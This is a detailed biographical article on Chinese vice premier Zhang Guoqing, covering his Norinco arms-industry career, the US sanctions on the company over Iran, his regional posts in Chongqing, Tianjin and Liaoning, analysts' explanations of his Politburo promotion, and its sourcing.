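# Zhang Guoqing: from Norinco executive to Chinese vice premier

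## Zhang's education and the Chinese system of posts

Zhang Guoqing (张国清, born 13 August 1964) is a Chinese politician and former arms-industry executive. He is one of four vice premiers, who are deputies to China's head of government, and he is a member of the Politburo, the leadership body of the ruling Communist Party. Since 7 December 2026 he has also been party secretary of Shanghai, the most senior post in the city.

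Zhang entered politics at 48, after working in the state arms industry at Norinco (China North Industries Corporation), which trades arms and builds projects abroad, and at Norinco Group (China North Industries Group Corporation), a separate state-owned conglomerate. He then served as mayor of Chongqing, mayor of Tianjin and party secretary of Liaoning province, and joined the Politburo in October 2022. As vice premier he oversees industry and information technology, among other fields. He represented China at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025.

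Most of the dates before 2018 in the table below come from China Vitae, an online database of Chinese officials' careers. Its entry has a gap between 1987 and 1996, so the jobs for those years come from the World Economic Forum's undated profile, *Zhang Guoqing*. The last line comes from a one-sentence notice by the state news agency Xinhua, *CPC Central Committee appoints Zhang Guoqing to concurrently serve as Shanghai Party* (2026).

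| Dates | Post | Kind of post |
|---|---|---|
| 1985–1987 | Postgraduate student, Nanjing | Study |
| 1987 to mid-1990s | Norinco: project manager, then assistant to the chief representative in Tehran, then deputy director and director of the Middle East division | Company |
| From 1995 | Deputy general manager, international trade department, Norinco | Company |
| 1996–2004 | Vice-president, Norinco | Company |
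| 1998–2004 | Party secretary, Norinco | Party, in a company |
| Before 2004 | General manager, China Wanbao Engineering | Company |
| 1999–2008 | Deputy general manager, Norinco Group | Company |
| 2004–2008 | President, Norinco | Company |
| From June 2007 | Party secretary, Norinco Group; vice-chairman, later chairman, of Norinco | Party and company |
| 2007–2012 | Alternate member, Central Committee | Party |
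| 2008–2013 | General manager, Norinco Group | Company |
| Since 2012 | Full member, Central Committee | Party |
| April 2013–December 2017 | Deputy party secretary, Chongqing | Party |
| December 2016–January 2018 | Acting mayor, then mayor, Chongqing | Government |
| December 2017–September 2020 | Deputy party secretary, Tianjin | Party |
| January 2018–September 2020 | Acting mayor, then mayor, Tianjin | Government |
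| September 2020–November 2022 | Party secretary, Liaoning | Party |
| 2021–2023 | Chairman, standing committee of the Liaoning People's Congress | Legislature |
| Since October 2022 | Member, Politburo | Party |
| Since March 2023 | Vice premier | Government |
| Since December 2026 | Party secretary, Shanghai | Party |

### Party posts and government posts

China has parallel hierarchies of posts in the Communist Party and the state, running from the capital down to the county. The party hierarchy is the more powerful one. As Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*, an online guide to the country's leadership, summarizes it, the party decides policy, the state implements it, and the military defends the party and the country.

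Every province and city therefore has a party committee as well as a government. The party secretary, who heads the committee, outranks the governor or mayor, who is normally a deputy secretary on the same committee. This is why Zhang's posts in Chongqing and Tianjin come in pairs. He served as mayor under a party secretary in both cities, and for his first three and a half years in Chongqing he was a deputy secretary but not yet mayor. He first held the top post in a region in 2020, in Liaoning. He is now party secretary in Shanghai, where he outranks the mayor. *中国副总理张国清兼任上海市委书记* (2026), an article in the Singapore daily Lianhe Zaobao, reports that Zhu Zhongming, the city's mayor and deputy secretary, promised him full support and cooperation.

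Chongqing and Tianjin, like Beijing and Shanghai, answer directly to the central government and have the same rank as provinces. The mayor of either city therefore ranks equally with a provincial governor and well above the mayor of an ordinary large city.

When a state post falls vacant, the party chooses first and a legislature votes afterwards. In Tianjin, for example, the party made Zhang deputy secretary in December 2017. He became acting mayor on 2 January 2018, and the city's legislature elected him mayor on 29 January, according to China Vitae's *Zhang Guoqing*. The same sequence took longer at the national level, where he entered the Politburo in October 2022 and the National People's Congress, China's legislature, endorsed him as vice premier on 12 March 2023, according to the government's website gov.cn. A party post needs no legislative vote. For the one in Shanghai, a decision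 of the Central Committee was enough.

The Central Committee has a few hundred members, including alternates, who attend without a vote. A party congress elects it every five years, and the committee then elects the Politburo and, from its members, a Standing Committee of seven. The leadership settles the names before these formal votes. According to Asia Society, party leader Xi Jinping replaced the occasional straw poll of senior officials with interviews, and he reportedly spoke with only 30 leaders before the 2022 congress, down from 57 in 2017.

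The Standing Committee meets about once a week and the full Politburo about once a month. The Politburo had 24 members when it took office in 2022; Lianhe Zaobao counts four whom the authorities have since put under investigation, among them Chen Jining, Zhang's predecessor in Shanghai. Nearly all the members have another job. Some run party departments, some head the party in a big city or province, and some belong to the State Council, the central government. The premier, Li Qiang, and the highest-ranking vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, sit on the Standing Committee. The other vice premiers, He Lifeng, Zhang and Liu Guozhong, are ordinary Politburo members. Zhang therefore takes part in discussing national policy and makes sure a group of ministries carries it out, but he does not attend the weekly meetings as a member. Any judgement of his record as vice premier should allow for the fact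 that much of what he announces will be policy that others set.

State-owned companies follow the same pattern on a smaller scale. A general manager or president runs the business, and the company also has a party committee or leading party group with its own secretary. One person can hold posts on both sides, as Zhang did from 1998 as vice-president and party secretary of Norinco.

### How officials move

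Zhang's 2013 move from an arms conglomerate to a city's party committee was a transfer within the same public service, though it is probably the entry in the table that readers used to other systems will find oddest. According to Lloyd's List's *Former Cosco Shipping executive named as vice-mayor of Shanghai*, the staff of state-owned enterprises are part of the public service, and senior executives and officials often trade places. The article gives the example of Zhang Wei, who went from a state shipping line to the Shanghai government. The party's personnel office, the Organization Department, handles senior appointments across companies, regions and ministries.

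Officials can change posts quickly. Zhu Zhongming became head of Zhejiang province's finance department in 2020, vice governor of Hunan later that year, a vice minister of finance in 2021 and deputy party secretary of Shanghai in July 2024, according to Caixin's *Vice Finance Minister Becomes Shanghai’s Deputy Party Chief* (2024). Each move also opens a vacancy, so one move leads to another. When the party sent Xi Jinping from Zhejiang to Shanghai in March 2007, it gave his old post to a deputy head of the Organization Department the same day, according to China Daily's *New Party chief named for Shanghai* (2007).

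Before Zhang Guoqing, Zhang Gaoli had also risen from a state company through regional posts to become vice premier, in 2013. He had managed a state oil company in the southern city of Maoming, then worked in Guangdong's provincial government and headed the party in Shenzhen, Shandong and Tianjin. But he left the oil company in 1985, in his late thirties, and had spent 27 years in regional politics when he joined the top leadership. Zhang Guoqing stayed unusually long in the state company, and had spent less than ten years in regional politics when he joined the Politburo.

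### Education

Zhang first studied electronic engineering, from 1981 to 1985, at the Changchun Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics (now Changchun University of Science and Technology) in north-east China. He joined the Communist Party in July 1984, a month before his twentieth birthday.

He then switched from electronics to international trade, which he studied as a postgraduate from 1985 to 1987 in the department of management engineering at the East China Institute of Technology in Nanjing (now Nanjing University of Science and Technology). The two subjects were sensible preparation for his next job, at Norinco, which sold equipment abroad. Some biographies credit him with a master's degree from the institute, but the official CVs mention only his later doctorate.

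Zhang took his doctorate in quantitative economics at the School of Economics and Management of Tsinghua University in Beijing between 2000 and 2004. Quantitative economics is the Chinese name for the branch of economics that uses mathematical and statistical models. His course was officially "in-service", meaning that he kept working while he studied. Throughout, he was vice-president and party secretary of Norinco and deputy general manager of Norinco Group.

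From September to November 2001, during his doctorate, he also attended an executive management course at Harvard Business School. China Vitae lists him as a student at Harvard for that year, which overstates a three-month course.

Xinhua's *Brief introductions of members of CPC central leading bodies* (2022) lists Zhang's professional title as senior engineer at the research fellow level, a high grade in the Chinese system of technical titles. Asia Society places him in a loose military-industrial group of leaders who rose through defence companies and technical ministries, and whom it describes as trained in aerospace, nuclear or weapons engineering. That description fits Zhang only roughly, because his first degree was in electronics, he later studied trade and economics, and his early posts at Norinco were in projects and sales rather than design.

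### What the record is worth

Almost everything public about Zhang's career comes from official CVs, which list his posts in order, often without dates, and never give the reasons for his appointments. The official announcements add little detail. When Shi Taifeng, the head of the Organization Department, presented Zhang to Shanghai's officials, he said the decision followed careful study and was based on the overall situation, the needs of the work and the state of the city's leadership team, according to Xinhua's *上海市委主要负责同志职务调整 张国清兼任上海市委书记* (2026). Those reasons would fit almost any appointment. He Guoqiang, who held Shi's post in 2007, said a little more about Xi Jinping, whom he described as "experienced in both Party management and economic reform", according to China Daily, but he didn't say who the other candidates were. Analysts who attribute one of Zhang's promotions to his technical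 background or political reliability may well be right, but they are inferring the reason from the pattern of his posts, and no document confirms it.

Secondary biographies add their own mistakes. Some are out of date, such as the World Economic Forum profile, which describes Zhang as "currently" mayor of Tianjin and, a few lines later, as vice premier from March 2023. More seriously, China Vitae uses a single name for Norinco, the trading company, and Norinco Group, the conglomerate. His presidency of the trading company in 2004 therefore reads as if he had taken over the conglomerate, which he did not run until 2008. The official CV in China Daily's *Zhang Guoqing* (2018) distinguishes the two companies.

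Sources disagree about his party rank at Norinco Group. Both that CV and Xinhua's summary of December 2026 list him as party secretary and general manager, while China Vitae and Lianhe Zaobao list him as general manager but only deputy party secretary. The most likely explanation comes from the World Economic Forum's list, which gives his posts as party secretary and deputy general manager in June 2007 and general manager at some later point. If so, he held the two top posts at different times, and the official summaries combine them.

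Sources also sometimes get Zhang's age wrong by a year. Some accounts say he was 42 when he became an alternate member of the Central Committee in October 2007, and cite this as evidence of how young he was for the post. He was born on 13 August 1964, so he had turned 43 two months earlier. Lianhe Zaobao gives his age as 49 when he moved to Chongqing in 2013, the result of subtracting his birth year from 2013, but he was still 48 that April.

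Zhang's official CVs date his "first job" to September 1985, when he began postgraduate study in Nanjing. The reason is unclear from the CVs. An employer may already have had him on its books, or his personnel file may count the two years of study as service. His time in the arms industry up to April 2013 comes to more than 27 years if counted from September 1985, but a safer figure is about 26 years, counted from 1987, when he finished in Nanjing and could start at Norinco full-time.

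## Norinco, 1987 to 2013

### Two companies with one short name

Norinco Group manufactures, while Norinco sells and builds abroad and has subsidiaries that produce oil and run mines. Norinco is also much older. The State Council approved its creation in 1980, according to Iran Watch's *China North Industries Corporation (NORINCO)*, an entry in an online database on Iran's weapons programmes and their suppliers.

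Norinco Group dates only from July 1999, according to its bond report, *公司债券 2016 年年度报告* (2017). It makes tanks, artillery, missiles, ammunition and explosives for the Chinese armed forces, along with civilian goods such as heavy trucks, railway axles and industrial chemicals. At the end of 2015 it had 276,600 employees, according to SASAC's *China North Industries Group Corporation* (2016). SASAC, the government commission that holds the state's shares in large companies, owns all of Norinco Group.

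Sources describe Norinco's ownership in two ways. The bond report treats it as a subsidiary of Norinco Group. *China North Industries Corporation* (2016), a working paper by the arms-trade research organisations IPIS and Omega Research Foundation, also cites Amnesty International as saying that Norinco Group owns half of the company and China South Industries Group, another arms conglomerate, owns the other half. Both descriptions may be right, because Norinco Group's accounts include every company it controls, whatever the size of its stake.

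China Vitae lists Zhang's posts at Norinco and its parent, Norinco Group, under one company name, but the founding dates help to tell them apart. He became a vice-president in 1996, before the group existed, so that post was at Norinco, as were the party secretaryship of 1998 and the presidency of 2004. His work for Norinco Group began in 1999, when he became one of the new conglomerate's deputy general managers and joined its leading party group. For about the next eight years he helped to run both the group and its subsidiary Norinco.

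### Tehran and the Middle East division

Zhang started at Norinco as a project manager for what the World Economic Forum calls "complete equipment projects" in the Middle East. In the Chinese export trade, the phrase means a whole plant or production line that the seller delivers and installs. The job fits Asia Society's *Aerospace Engineers to Communist Party Leaders*, which reports that he spent nearly a decade promoting cooperation with the Middle East, especially Iran, on manufacturing arms as well as trading them. That decade must run from 1987 to about 1996 and so include his years in Tehran, from 1989 to 1993, although the article's wording places them afterwards.

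He was in his twenties and was assistant to the chief representative. Western governments had just imposed economic and technological sanctions on China over the crackdown on the Tiananmen protests in June 1989. Iran had ended an eight-year war with Iraq in the summer of 1988, and it too had trouble buying Western weapons and machinery. The two countries had good reason to trade, and Norinco, a state company that could supply both arms and factories, was well placed to profit.

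Zhang's CVs don't mention any contracts, customers or sums from this period. Iran Watch cites reports that Norinco shipped metals and chemicals used in missile production to Iran's Shahid Bagheri Industrial Group, but it doesn't date the shipments. As an assistant in the Tehran office, Zhang probably saw much of Norinco's Iranian business but had little say in it.

Back in Beijing, he became deputy director and then director of the Middle East division. In 1995 he became a deputy general manager of the international trade department. Iran seems to have been a good place to start a career at Norinco. Zhao Gang, who later became the company's president, was deputy director of the same division in 1997 and 1998 and then its representative in Tehran until 2000, according to China Vitae.

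### Senior posts and the Central Committee

Zhang was a vice-president of Norinco at about 32 and headed its party committee two years later. Before 2004 he was also general manager of China Wanbao Engineering, a Norinco subsidiary. IPIS and Omega Research Foundation describe it as a builder of military and civilian projects, including factories for solid rocket and missile propellants. By April 2004 Zhang was president of Norinco.

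His posts from June 2007 are less clear. According to the World Economic Forum, he became vice-chairman, later chairman, of Norinco that month, as well as party secretary of the group. China Vitae lists him as president of Norinco until 2008, but it also lists Zhao Gang as president from 2007, so Zhang probably left that job in mid-2007.

Zhang's party title is uncertain. He could well have been the group's party secretary first and its general manager from 2008, since the party secretary of a large Chinese state company is often also a deputy general manager, and the general manager a deputy secretary. But sources confuse the two companies so often that he may have been party secretary at Norinco in 2007, and none of the CVs gives an end date that would settle this.

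Zhang was probably never chairman of Norinco Group. Some online biographies give him that title for 2008 to 2013, but the official CV in China Daily does not, and the World Economic Forum lists him as chairman only of Norinco.

In October 2007 the party congress elected him an alternate member of the Central Committee. According to the dated CVs, he took over Norinco Group only in 2008, although Asia Society describes him as its chief executive at the time of the congress. He was a company manager who had never worked in a city or provincial government, which was unusual for an alternate but not unique. Yuan Jiajun, an engineer who had commanded China's crewed space programme, became an alternate at the same congress. The 2012 congress made Zhang a full member while he was running the group.

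### US sanctions

In 2003 the US government began a series of sanctions on Norinco. The Federal Register (2003), the government's official journal, published the first notice on 23 May, and the sanctions took effect from 9 May. For two years they barred US agencies from buying from the company or assisting it, and banned imports of its goods. The State Department also suspended licences for arms exports to Norinco until further notice.

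The notice accused Norinco of "missile technology proliferation activities" but gave no further details, including which country had received the technology. A State Department release from the same day, USINFO's *U.S. Sanctions Chinese Firm For Sale of Missile Technology* (2003), attributed the connection with Iran to news reports. But officials told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that the case concerned sales to the Shahid Hemmat Industrial Group, an Iranian missile builder.

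In June the US government penalised Norinco again, along with four other Chinese companies, this time under the Iran Nonproliferation Act of 2000, a law against weapons-related transfers to Iran. The State Department refused to give details of what the companies had sold, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Imposes Sanctions on China, North Korea*.

The September sanctions, set out in the State Department's *Bureau of Nonproliferation; Imposition of Missile Proliferation Sanctions Against a Chinese Entity* (2003), banned imports from Norinco for two years and denied it licences for goods controlled under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among exporting countries to limit the spread of missiles. Because China had a non-market economy, US law extended the penalties to the Chinese government's work on missiles, electronics, space systems and military aircraft.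 Washington refused licences and contracts for this government work but, citing national security, exempted it from the import ban for a year.

The table sets the sanctions beside Zhang's posts. The dates from 2004 onwards come from Iran Watch.

| Date | Legal basis | Zhang's posts |
|---|---|---|
| 9 May 2003 | Executive Order 12938, on weapons proliferation | Vice-president and party secretary, Norinco; deputy general manager, Norinco Group |
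| June 2003 | Iran Nonproliferation Act | The same |
| 19 September 2003 | Arms Export Control Act and Export Administration Act | The same |
| 1 April 2004 | Iran Nonproliferation Act | Became president of Norinco at about this time; deputy general manager, Norinco Group |
| 23 September 2004 | Iran Nonproliferation Act | President, Norinco; deputy general manager, Norinco Group |
| 27 December 2004 | Iran Nonproliferation Act | The same |
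| 23 December 2005 | Iran Nonproliferation Act, for two years | The same |

Norinco was under US sanctions for nearly all of Zhang's presidency. When the first import ban expired in May 2005, the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, noted in *Change to nonproliferation listing* (2005) that the September 2003 ban still applied. VOA put the cost at more than $100 million in lost exports to the United States over two years, while officials quoted by The Washington Times (2003) spoke of "hundreds of millions".

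China's Foreign Ministry denied that Norinco was helping Iran's missile programme and called the sanctions unreasonable, VOA reported. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times, the ministry added that China had always opposed the spread of weapons of mass destruction and the rockets that carry them. China had published controls on missile exports in August 2002, but doubts about enforcement persisted, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). A sale after that date could have broken China's own rules, but the US notices did not say when the sales took place.

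Zhang's name does not appear in the May or September notice, and Iran Watch's entry on all seven rounds lists no Norinco executive. These were administrative measures against a company, and the government did not have to establish who had approved a sale. In 1996, by contrast, US prosecutors had indicted Norinco employees over a plan to import 2,000 automatic rifles into California.

The case for holding Zhang responsible therefore rests on the jobs he held. The 2004 sanctions concerned transfers at any time since 1 January 1999, so he may not have been president when the goods moved. But he was already the company's party secretary by then, and he knew its Iranian business better than most. He very likely knew something about major sales to Iran, but the public evidence does not show whether he approved the ones that Washington objected to.

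Saddam Hussein's government approached Norinco in 2000 about buying 200 gyroscopes suitable for cruise missiles, according to Iran Watch's summary of findings by the Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched Iraq for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion. The team could not establish that Norinco delivered any, but it recovered documents indicating that the company had agreed to keep dealing with Iraq, despite a debt of more than $3.06 billion, on the understanding that nobody would tell Beijing. If the documents are accurate, Norinco's managers sometimes acted without their government's knowledge, which makes it harder to assume that the state-owned company only carried out state policy. Zhang was one of those managers, but Iran Watch does not say which of them handled Iraq.

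### Oil, mines and the group's growth

During Zhang's presidency Norinco expanded well beyond arms and construction. Press reports collected by IPIS and Omega Research Foundation describe many of its subsidiaries' projects from those years. In April 2005 Wanbao Mining, a Norinco company, opened a copper and cobalt smelter in the Democratic Republic of the Congo through a joint venture in which it held 51 per cent. By July 2006 Norinco companies had agreed to form joint ventures with Zimbabwe's state mining corporation for copper, chrome and platinum. In 2010, when Zhang was running the whole group, Wanbao Mining took over the Monywa copper project in Myanmar with a conglomerate owned by the country's army.

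The newsletter Africa Confidential reported in 2013 that many of the Zimbabwean deals appeared to be barter for past or current arms shipments. Norinco also had an oil company, Zhenhua Oil, which explored for, extracted and traded petroleum.

In 2011, Norinco Group became the first Chinese arms group to reach 300 billion yuan in operating revenue, or roughly $46 billion at the time. By 2012 it was in the Fortune Global 500, Fortune magazine's annual ranking of the world's largest companies by revenue. Both results came during Zhang's five years as general manager and are usually cited as evidence that he did the job well.

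Revenue overstates how well this kind of company does, because trading oil and metals brings in a lot of money but leaves little profit. The earliest detailed breakdown in Norinco Group's bond report is for 2014, the year after Zhang left. Total revenue that year was 404 billion yuan, and 38 per cent of it came from "overseas strategic resources", mostly from Central Asia, the Middle East and Africa. Their share rose to 43 per cent in 2016, when the group made a net profit of 10.5 billion yuan on revenue of 407 billion, a margin of about 2.6 per cent.

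Much of the growth had causes outside the company. According to the bond report, the Chinese government responded to the 2008 financial crisis with looser credit and large public works, which helped sustain domestic demand in Zhang's first years in charge. A maker of trucks, construction machinery and explosives would have gained from that under almost any manager. The group's military sales, by its own account, depend heavily on the defence budget and a single customer. Other arms groups also grew very large, and eight of the ten biggest were in the Fortune Global 500 in 2021, according to Asia Society.

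Oil prices also affected the group's results. In 2015, after Zhang had left, revenue fell by about 17 billion yuan, and oil and chemical products accounted for more than 14 billion of the drop. The bond report attributes this to the collapse in crude prices. Prices were high for much of Zhang's tenure, so some of the results that look like good management were probably due to the oil market.

The stimulus and rising demand from the armed forces do not explain the group's lead over the other arms conglomerates, which benefited from both. Norinco Group may have started out bigger, since it says it has long been among the largest in the sector. The other likely reason is its expansion into oil and minerals, which is Zhang's best claim to personal credit. Norinco opened its smelter in Congo and agreed the Zimbabwean ventures while he was its president, and resources abroad later became the group's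 largest source of revenue. But this expansion followed a national policy of sending state companies overseas, and his CVs do not mention any mines or oil contracts. He probably deserves some credit for carrying out the policy well, but most of the growth would likely have come without him.

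## Chongqing, Tianjin, Liaoning and the Politburo, 2013 to 2022

### Chongqing

Zhang arrived in Chongqing, a municipality of about 30 million people in south-west China, in April 2013 as deputy party secretary. Three months later he also took charge of the city's party school, as deputies in his position usually do. The deputy secretary post was modest for a full member of the Central Committee. Only one other deputy secretary of a province or municipality was a full member at the time: Ma Xingrui, who had come from the space industry. The leadership was probably preparing both men for higher office.

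Zhang's public record as deputy secretary is thin. In January 2016 he told the commission that manages Chongqing's state companies to tailor its guidance to each company. In April he visited a state-owned chemical and pharmaceutical group and called for steady progress on "supply-side structural reform", the central government's programme for cutting excess capacity and debt. Both remarks were typical of deputy secretaries in China at the time.

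Zhang became acting mayor of Chongqing on 30 December 2016, when Huang Qifan stepped down after 15 years in the city, and the city's legislature elected him mayor in January 2017. Chongqing's economy was among the fastest-growing in the country when he took over. Its output grew by 10.7 per cent in 2016, 9.3 per cent in 2017, his only full year as mayor, and 6.0 per cent in 2018, after he had left. Those figures are weak evidence of how well he did the job. Chongqing depended heavily on its carmakers, and national car sales fell in 2018.

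Chongqing Iron and Steel is a better test, because the city controlled it. The company lost about 4.7 billion yuan in 2016. A court began restructuring it in July 2017, and by the end of the year a fund backed by Baowu, China's largest state steel group, had taken control. In 2018 the company made a profit of about 1.8 billion yuan. The city government had to give up control of its steelmaker, which local governments often resist, and as mayor Zhang shares the credit for that. But the court and the new investors worked out the terms, and the recovery in steel prices helped every mill still open.

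On 15 July 2017, the party leadership replaced Chongqing's party secretary, Sun Zhengcai, with Chen Min'er. Sun was a Politburo member whom many observers had considered a possible successor to Xi Jinping. In 2018 a court sentenced him to life in prison for taking bribes worth 170 million yuan. Zhang had served on the party committee under Sun for more than four years, so investigators would certainly have looked at him. The leadership evidently still trusted him, since he stayed on as mayor under Chen, kept his Central Committee seat at the party congress that October and received a post of equal rank in Tianjin within six months.

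### Tianjin

In Tianjin, a port city near Beijing, Zhang took over from Wang Dongfeng on 2 January 2018 and served under the party secretary, Li Hongzhong.

Nine days after Zhang took over, Tianjin's Binhai district, a large industrial and financial zone on the coast, admitted that it had overstated its 2016 output. It cut the figure by a third, from about 1 trillion yuan to 665 billion. The district had been counting companies that were registered there but did their business elsewhere. Some accounts credit Zhang with the correction, but officials must have prepared it before he arrived.

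A larger correction came later in his term. After a national economic census, statisticians cut Tianjin's 2018 output by 29 per cent, from 1,881 billion yuan to 1,336 billion. The census covered the whole country, so this wasn't Zhang's decision either, but he had to govern a city whose economy was much smaller than its plans had assumed. Tianjin's economy grew by 3.6 per cent in 2018 and 4.8 per cent in 2019, when the national rate was 6 per cent or more.

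Tianjin's leaders hoped that new industries, particularly artificial intelligence, would make up for some of this. Since 2017 the city had hosted the World Intelligence Congress, an annual AI conference that it organises with central ministries. The congress gave Zhang his first regular public role in AI policy. In May 2018, at the first congress held while he was mayor, Tianjin announced a fund of 100 billion yuan (about $16 billion) for the AI industry. Chinese cities often announce the target size of such a fund long before they have raised the money, so the figure is better evidence of what Tianjin planned than of what it spent.

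### Liaoning

On 1 September 2020 Zhang became party secretary of Liaoning, an industrial province in the north-east. At 56 he was the youngest of China's 31 provincial party secretaries, according to Asia Society. He remained the youngest for about a year, until Li Ganjie, who is three months younger, became party secretary of Shandong.

Liaoning has a large defence industry, including the Dalian shipyards, and the party seems to have wanted leaders there who, like Zhang, knew the sector. *Xi Jinping Has Further Boosted the Military-Industrial Group of China* (Ding and Tang, 2024) lists Zhang's predecessor, Chen Qiufa, as a veteran of the space industry and his successor, Hao Peng, as a veteran of aviation.

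Seven weeks after Zhang arrived, Brilliance Auto, BMW's Chinese partner, failed to repay a bond of 1 billion yuan. The provincial government owned most of the company. By mid-November it had missed payments totalling 6.5 billion yuan, and on 20 November a court in Shenyang, the provincial capital, accepted a creditor's request to restructure it. Investors had assumed that a province would rescue such an important company, and the default unsettled the whole Chinese bond market. Zhang inherited the debts, but he was the most senior of the provincial leaders responsible for the decision to let the case go to court instead of paying the bondholders.

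The merger of Liaoning's two big steelmakers took longer to arrange. Ansteel, which belongs to the central government, and Bengang, which belonged to the province, are in neighbouring cities. Officials first announced a merger in 2005 but never completed it. In August 2021 Liaoning agreed to give Ansteel 51 per cent of Bengang without payment. The combined group could make 63 million tonnes of steel a year, making it the world's third-largest steelmaker. The central government wanted fewer and larger steel companies and had to approve the deal, but Liaoning still had to give up control of one of its largest companies, which its leaders had been unwilling to do for 16 years. The merger is probably the strongest item in Zhang's regional record.

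The power cuts of September 2021 were a failure for Liaoning under Zhang, although he did not cause the shortage behind them. Coal was scarce and expensive across China, price controls forced power stations to generate at a loss, and a drop in wind power worsened the shortage in the north-east. From 23 September the grid operator cut off households as well as factories, often without warning. Traffic lights went out in Shenyang, and 23 workers at a foundry in Liaoyang went to hospital with gas poisoning after the ventilation stopped. A provincial government helps decide who loses power first and how much notice they get, and Liaoning did badly on both.

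Liaoning's economy grew by 5.8 per cent in 2021, compared with about 8 per cent nationally. Zhang stayed until 28 November 2022, five weeks after he joined the Politburo.

### Why the party promoted him

Economic growth doesn't explain Zhang's promotion, since both Tianjin and Liaoning grew more slowly than the country as a whole while he was there. A personal connection to Xi doesn't obviously explain it either. Several new Politburo members had worked under Xi in Fujian or Zhejiang, but Zhang had never held a post in any province Xi ran.

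The best-known explanation for his promotion to the Politburo is his background in the arms industry. Asia Society's paper of February 2023, by the political scientist Guoguang Wu, lists Zhang and four others with similar careers among the 13 new members: Yuan Jiajun, Ma Xingrui, Li Ganjie and Liu Guozhong. The average age of the five was 59.6, about five years below that of the other members.

Wu argues that the arms industry produces the kind of official Xi wants. Its engineers win their university places in hard competition and must keep their skills up to date, whereas many older leaders with engineering degrees had long since become ordinary bureaucrats. Its senior managers have run some of the largest companies in the world. The party also investigates their politics before they enter a military-industrial university and again before they start work. Wu also thinks Xi admires how the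 industry operates. The state owns the companies and can concentrate the whole country's resources on one technical goal, as it did for the atomic bomb under Mao, but the companies also trade on world markets. In Wu's account, Xi promoted the managers to apply the same methods to the rest of the economy.

Zhang fits the part about management much better than the part about engineering. Wu, like other analysts, infers Xi's motives from the careers of the people Xi promoted.

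The number of people in the group depends on the definition. Ding and Tang, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, include officials who made their careers in defence companies or at one of seven universities with close ties to the military. They count only work done before an official reached vice-ministerial rank, the level at which the central Organization Department takes over appointments, and they exclude people who only studied at one of the universities. This gives four Politburo members, all of Wu's five except Li Ganjie. Ding and Tang don't explain his absence, but he spent his early career at the nuclear safety regulator, which is neither a defence company nor a university.

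Even a count of four may be too high, because Liu Guozhong worked in the arms industry only from 1982 to 1985, straight after university. Wu himself calls him "not a typical military-industrial figure". If the group includes only people who held senior posts in an arms conglomerate, three remain: Zhang, Yuan and Ma.

| Member | Work in the sector | Post in October 2022 | In Ding and Tang's count | Position in late 2026 |
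|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Guoqing | Arms trade and manufacturing, 1987–2013 | Party secretary, Liaoning | Yes | Vice premier and party secretary, Shanghai |
| Yuan Jiajun | Space, 1984–2012 | Party secretary, Zhejiang | Yes | Party secretary, Chongqing |
| Ma Xingrui | Space, 1996–2012 | Party secretary, Xinjiang | Yes | Expelled from the party |
| Liu Guozhong | Arms manufacturing, 1982–1985 | Party secretary, Shaanxi | Yes | Vice premier |
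| Li Ganjie | Nuclear safety | Party secretary, Shandong | No | Head, United Front Work Department |

All five were provincial party secretaries when they joined the Politburo, and that post is the usual last step before it. But the other promotions of October 2022 suggest that success as provincial leaders does not fully explain their rise, which supports Wu's argument that their earlier careers mattered. Only six sitting provincial secretaries joined the Politburo that month, and the sixth, Yin Li of Fujian, had trained in medicine. The party passed over about 20 other secretaries who had no arms-industry background.

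An arms-industry career did not guarantee promotion, however. Zhang Qingwei, the party secretary of Hunan, had once been Ma's and Yuan's superior at the state space corporation, and Xu Qin, the party secretary of Heilongjiang, had begun his career in arms manufacturing, but neither joined the Politburo. Both were 61, so age may have counted against them, although Ma joined at 63.

Zhang's arms industry background probably helped him, mainly by getting him into regional government at a high level in 2013. By 2022 he had also worked in the governments of two big cities and a province, had been a full member of the Central Committee for ten years and, at 58, was further from retirement than nearly all his rivals. The evidence doesn't show how much each of these advantages helped.

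### Whether the group is a faction

Ding and Tang think the group could become a faction. Its members often went to the same few universities, and the defence industry is so closed that people in it deal mostly with one another. But they conclude that it isn't a faction yet, because they think a faction must have a member who has reached the Politburo Standing Committee, and this group has none.

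Whether the members act together is a more basic question than their rank, and Ding and Tang offer little evidence that they do. They suggest Zhang as one of two possible centres of the network because of his links with two officials. He and Wu Zhenglong, now a state councillor, a rank just below vice premier, overlapped on Chongqing's party committee in 2013 and 2014. He and Zhao Gang, who was governor of Shaanxi when Ding and Tang wrote, worked together from 1993 to 1995 and from 2011 to 2013. The article places the earlier period at Norinco Group, which did not exist until 1999, and the later one at Norinco, so it has probably swapped the two companies. Either way, having worked together does not show that the officials are allies, and they could even be rivals.

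Their figures on the group's growth are mixed. The Central Committee chosen in 2017 had 17 members with this background, and the one chosen in 2022 had 15. The number of provinces and cities with such an official in one of the two top posts fell from 13 to six. The group clearly gained only in the Politburo, where it went from no members to four. Ding and Tang conclude that it became stronger overall, which is reasonable if a vice premier matters more than several governors. But the same numbers could mean that one successful generation had reached the top with fewer people behind it.

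### Wu's second thoughts

Wu (2024), in *Xi Jinping's Self-Defeating Governance*, still holds that Xi promoted arms-industry managers to make China self-reliant in technology, but is much more pessimistic than in his first paper a year earlier and argues that the plan was failing. China's economy had fallen from 75.3 per cent of the size of the US economy in 2021 to 70.3 per cent in 2022. A state fund launched in 2014 with $45 billion had not given China a leading position in advanced chips, and the money had led to corruption.

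These are weak grounds for judging Zhang and his colleagues. Relative output fell in a year of severe Covid lockdowns and a strong dollar, before they took up their national posts. The chip fund was eight years old when they joined the Politburo.

Wu also argues that Xi both wanted and feared the arms-industry leaders because they were the most coherent group in the top leadership, younger than most of their colleagues, highly competent and close to the armed forces. He points to the purge that began in 2023, when several heads of arms companies lost their seats on China's main political advisory body. One was Liu Shiquan, the chairman of Norinco Group, although Liu had spent much of his career in the missile industry and took over the group long after Zhang had left.

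Wu acknowledges that the group had shown no sign of challenging Xi. His theory is also hard to test because it can explain almost any outcome. Wu could attribute a member's rise to Xi's need for his skills, or a member's fall to Xi's fear of his influence.

### The other members by late 2026

Ma Xingrui is the only one of the five to have been disgraced. He left his post in Xinjiang in 2025, and the authorities confirmed in April 2026 that they were investigating him. In July the party expelled him and sent his case to prosecutors. According to Xinhua's *Ma Xingrui expelled from CPC, public office* (2026), investigators found that he had taken huge sums in return for help with business deals, contracts and promotions, and had let relatives profit from his position. The official summary doesn't mention the space industry, which he had left more than a decade earlier.

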